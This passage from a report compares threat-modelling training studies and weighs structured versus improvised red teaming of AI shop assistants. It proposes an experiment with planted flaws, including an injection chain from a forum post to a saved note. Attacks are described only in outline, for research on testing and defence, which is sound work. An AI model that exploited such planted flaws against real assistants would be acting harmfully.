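The STRIDE experiments provide some indirect evidence about training. The students in the 2013 study had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who by one account had two hours at most. The students rated drawing the system and matching its parts to threat categories as easy, and finding and documenting threats as normally difficult. Yet they missed most of the threats in the catalogue, and the researchers concluded that the students didn't realise how many they had missed. Asking students only whether they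 felt able to use STRIDE would therefore have made the course look successful.

Across the ten teams, those that found the search for threats harder tended to find more correct threats, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The researchers suggest that these teams were more aware of how difficult the task was, but finding more threats could equally have made the work harder. The researchers recommend that training stress overlooked threats, which a teacher could do by showing learners after each exercise what they missed.

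The students in the 2018 experiment judged their accuracy better than their completeness. Most thought that 50% to 75% of the threats they listed were correct, which was close to the truth, but fewer than half judged their completeness accurately. Completeness is harder to judge because people can't check threats they haven't listed.

Security expertise may matter less than one would expect. Tuma and colleagues found that it had only a small effect on the quality of results in their industrial cases. But few people took part, and expertise built up over years is different from what a three-day course provides.

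Other evidence consists of opinions. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers at the company they studied, who had only read a report on the three methods and had not used any of them. One said of data leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn’t have caught that on our own". The developers also asked for templates and short training sessions. The survey did not test their skill or learning. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a qualitative case study of an organisation that adopted threat modelling for the first time. A study like that can explain how staff responded to the change, but without a comparison group it can't show how many flaws they would have found anyway.

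None of these studies compared a trained group with an untrained one, and none tested whether an AI security course improves performance on an unfamiliar application. Exam results wouldn't show whether the course helped, because a candidate who passes may have been able to pass before taking the course.

### Intuition or structure

Some testers would object that these methods neglect the creativity a good attacker needs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper about the mental health of red teamers, describes their work as "creative and subversive". There is evidence that creativity helps. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to each failure broke defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. A tester filling in a table may also invent entries, as the students did, or ignore an odd reply because it doesn't fit any row.

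The STRIDE results are another argument for this side. Ten teams had the same lectures, the same catalogue and the same system to analyse. One team found 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The method didn't give the second team whatever made the first so much better. That might have been intuition, but it could also have been effort or the choice of which part of the system to analyse.

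The main weakness in the case for intuition is that people remember the hunches that worked. A tester who finds a dramatic flaw on instinct has no record of the sources they never considered. Newcomers also have little intuition to draw on. The four student teams that assumed a login existed were bright and motivated, yet they overlooked the subject even when the task named it. Majumdar and colleagues add that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing AI red teaming. Without such criteria, it's hard to tell whether a tester who succeeds by improvising is skilled or lucky.

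Structure and improvisation probably help with different parts of the job. A table of sources and sinks helps testers decide where to look and shows what they haven't tried. Once they are attacking one route, they need to adapt to how the assistant reacts. This division fits the evidence on both sides, though none of these studies tested it directly. Newcomers should start with the structured part, because it is easier to teach and another person can check it.

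A company can also gather some evidence of its own. The shop could have one tester follow the structured method while a second, who hasn't seen the diagram or the table, explores freely for the same number of hours. If they find $a$ and $b$ flaws, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

The overlap between two testers' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws an application has, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. If the testers find 8 and 6 flaws, with 4 in common, the estimate is 8 times 6 divided by 4, or 12. Together they have found 10, so about two remain. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that one tester finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice both tend to find the obvious flaws, which makes the estimate too low. The flaws that only one tester found are the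 most informative, because they show what the other's way of working missed.

### An experiment that would answer all three questions

A better test would use a copy of the shop assistant with 12 planted flaws. Some would lie in a single component, such as the missing lock on refunds, and others would take a chain of steps to exploit, such as a forum post that leads to a saved note. The shop would rank the flaws by harm before testing began. People who don't know the structured method should choose them, preferably from real incidents, since flaws copied from a threat list would favour testers who use that list.

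The researchers would assign individual testers at random to four groups:

| | Structured method | Free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| **Course on mapping AI applications** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Course of equal length on another security topic** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Testers in groups 1 and 3 would get written instructions for the method, so that group 3 could follow it without the course. Everyone would have two days and the same tools. A flaw would count as found only if a server log, test mailbox or payment record proved it, and the markers wouldn't know which group each tester was in. They would separately count all flaws, high-ranked flaws and false reports. Testers would also estimate how many flaws they had missed, so that researchers could compare confidence with skill.

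The number of testers depends on how much individuals vary. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each side of a comparison needs about

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in the number of flaws found and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If $\sigma$ is 2 flaws and $\delta$ is 1.5, the answer is 28. The same 56 people can serve for both comparisons, since half of them use the method and half take the mapping course. With teams of four instead of individuals, the experiment would need 224 people, which helps to explain why studies with ten or even 27 teams leave so much undecided. It would need more people still to show whether the method helps only those who have taken the course.

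A month later, the same testers should examine a different application, perhaps a clinic's booking assistant, without instructions. If the trained group did better only on the shop assistant, the skills they learned would not have carried over to other applications. The second application should also include one feature with no planted flaws, to see whether testers can report that they looked carefully and found nothing.
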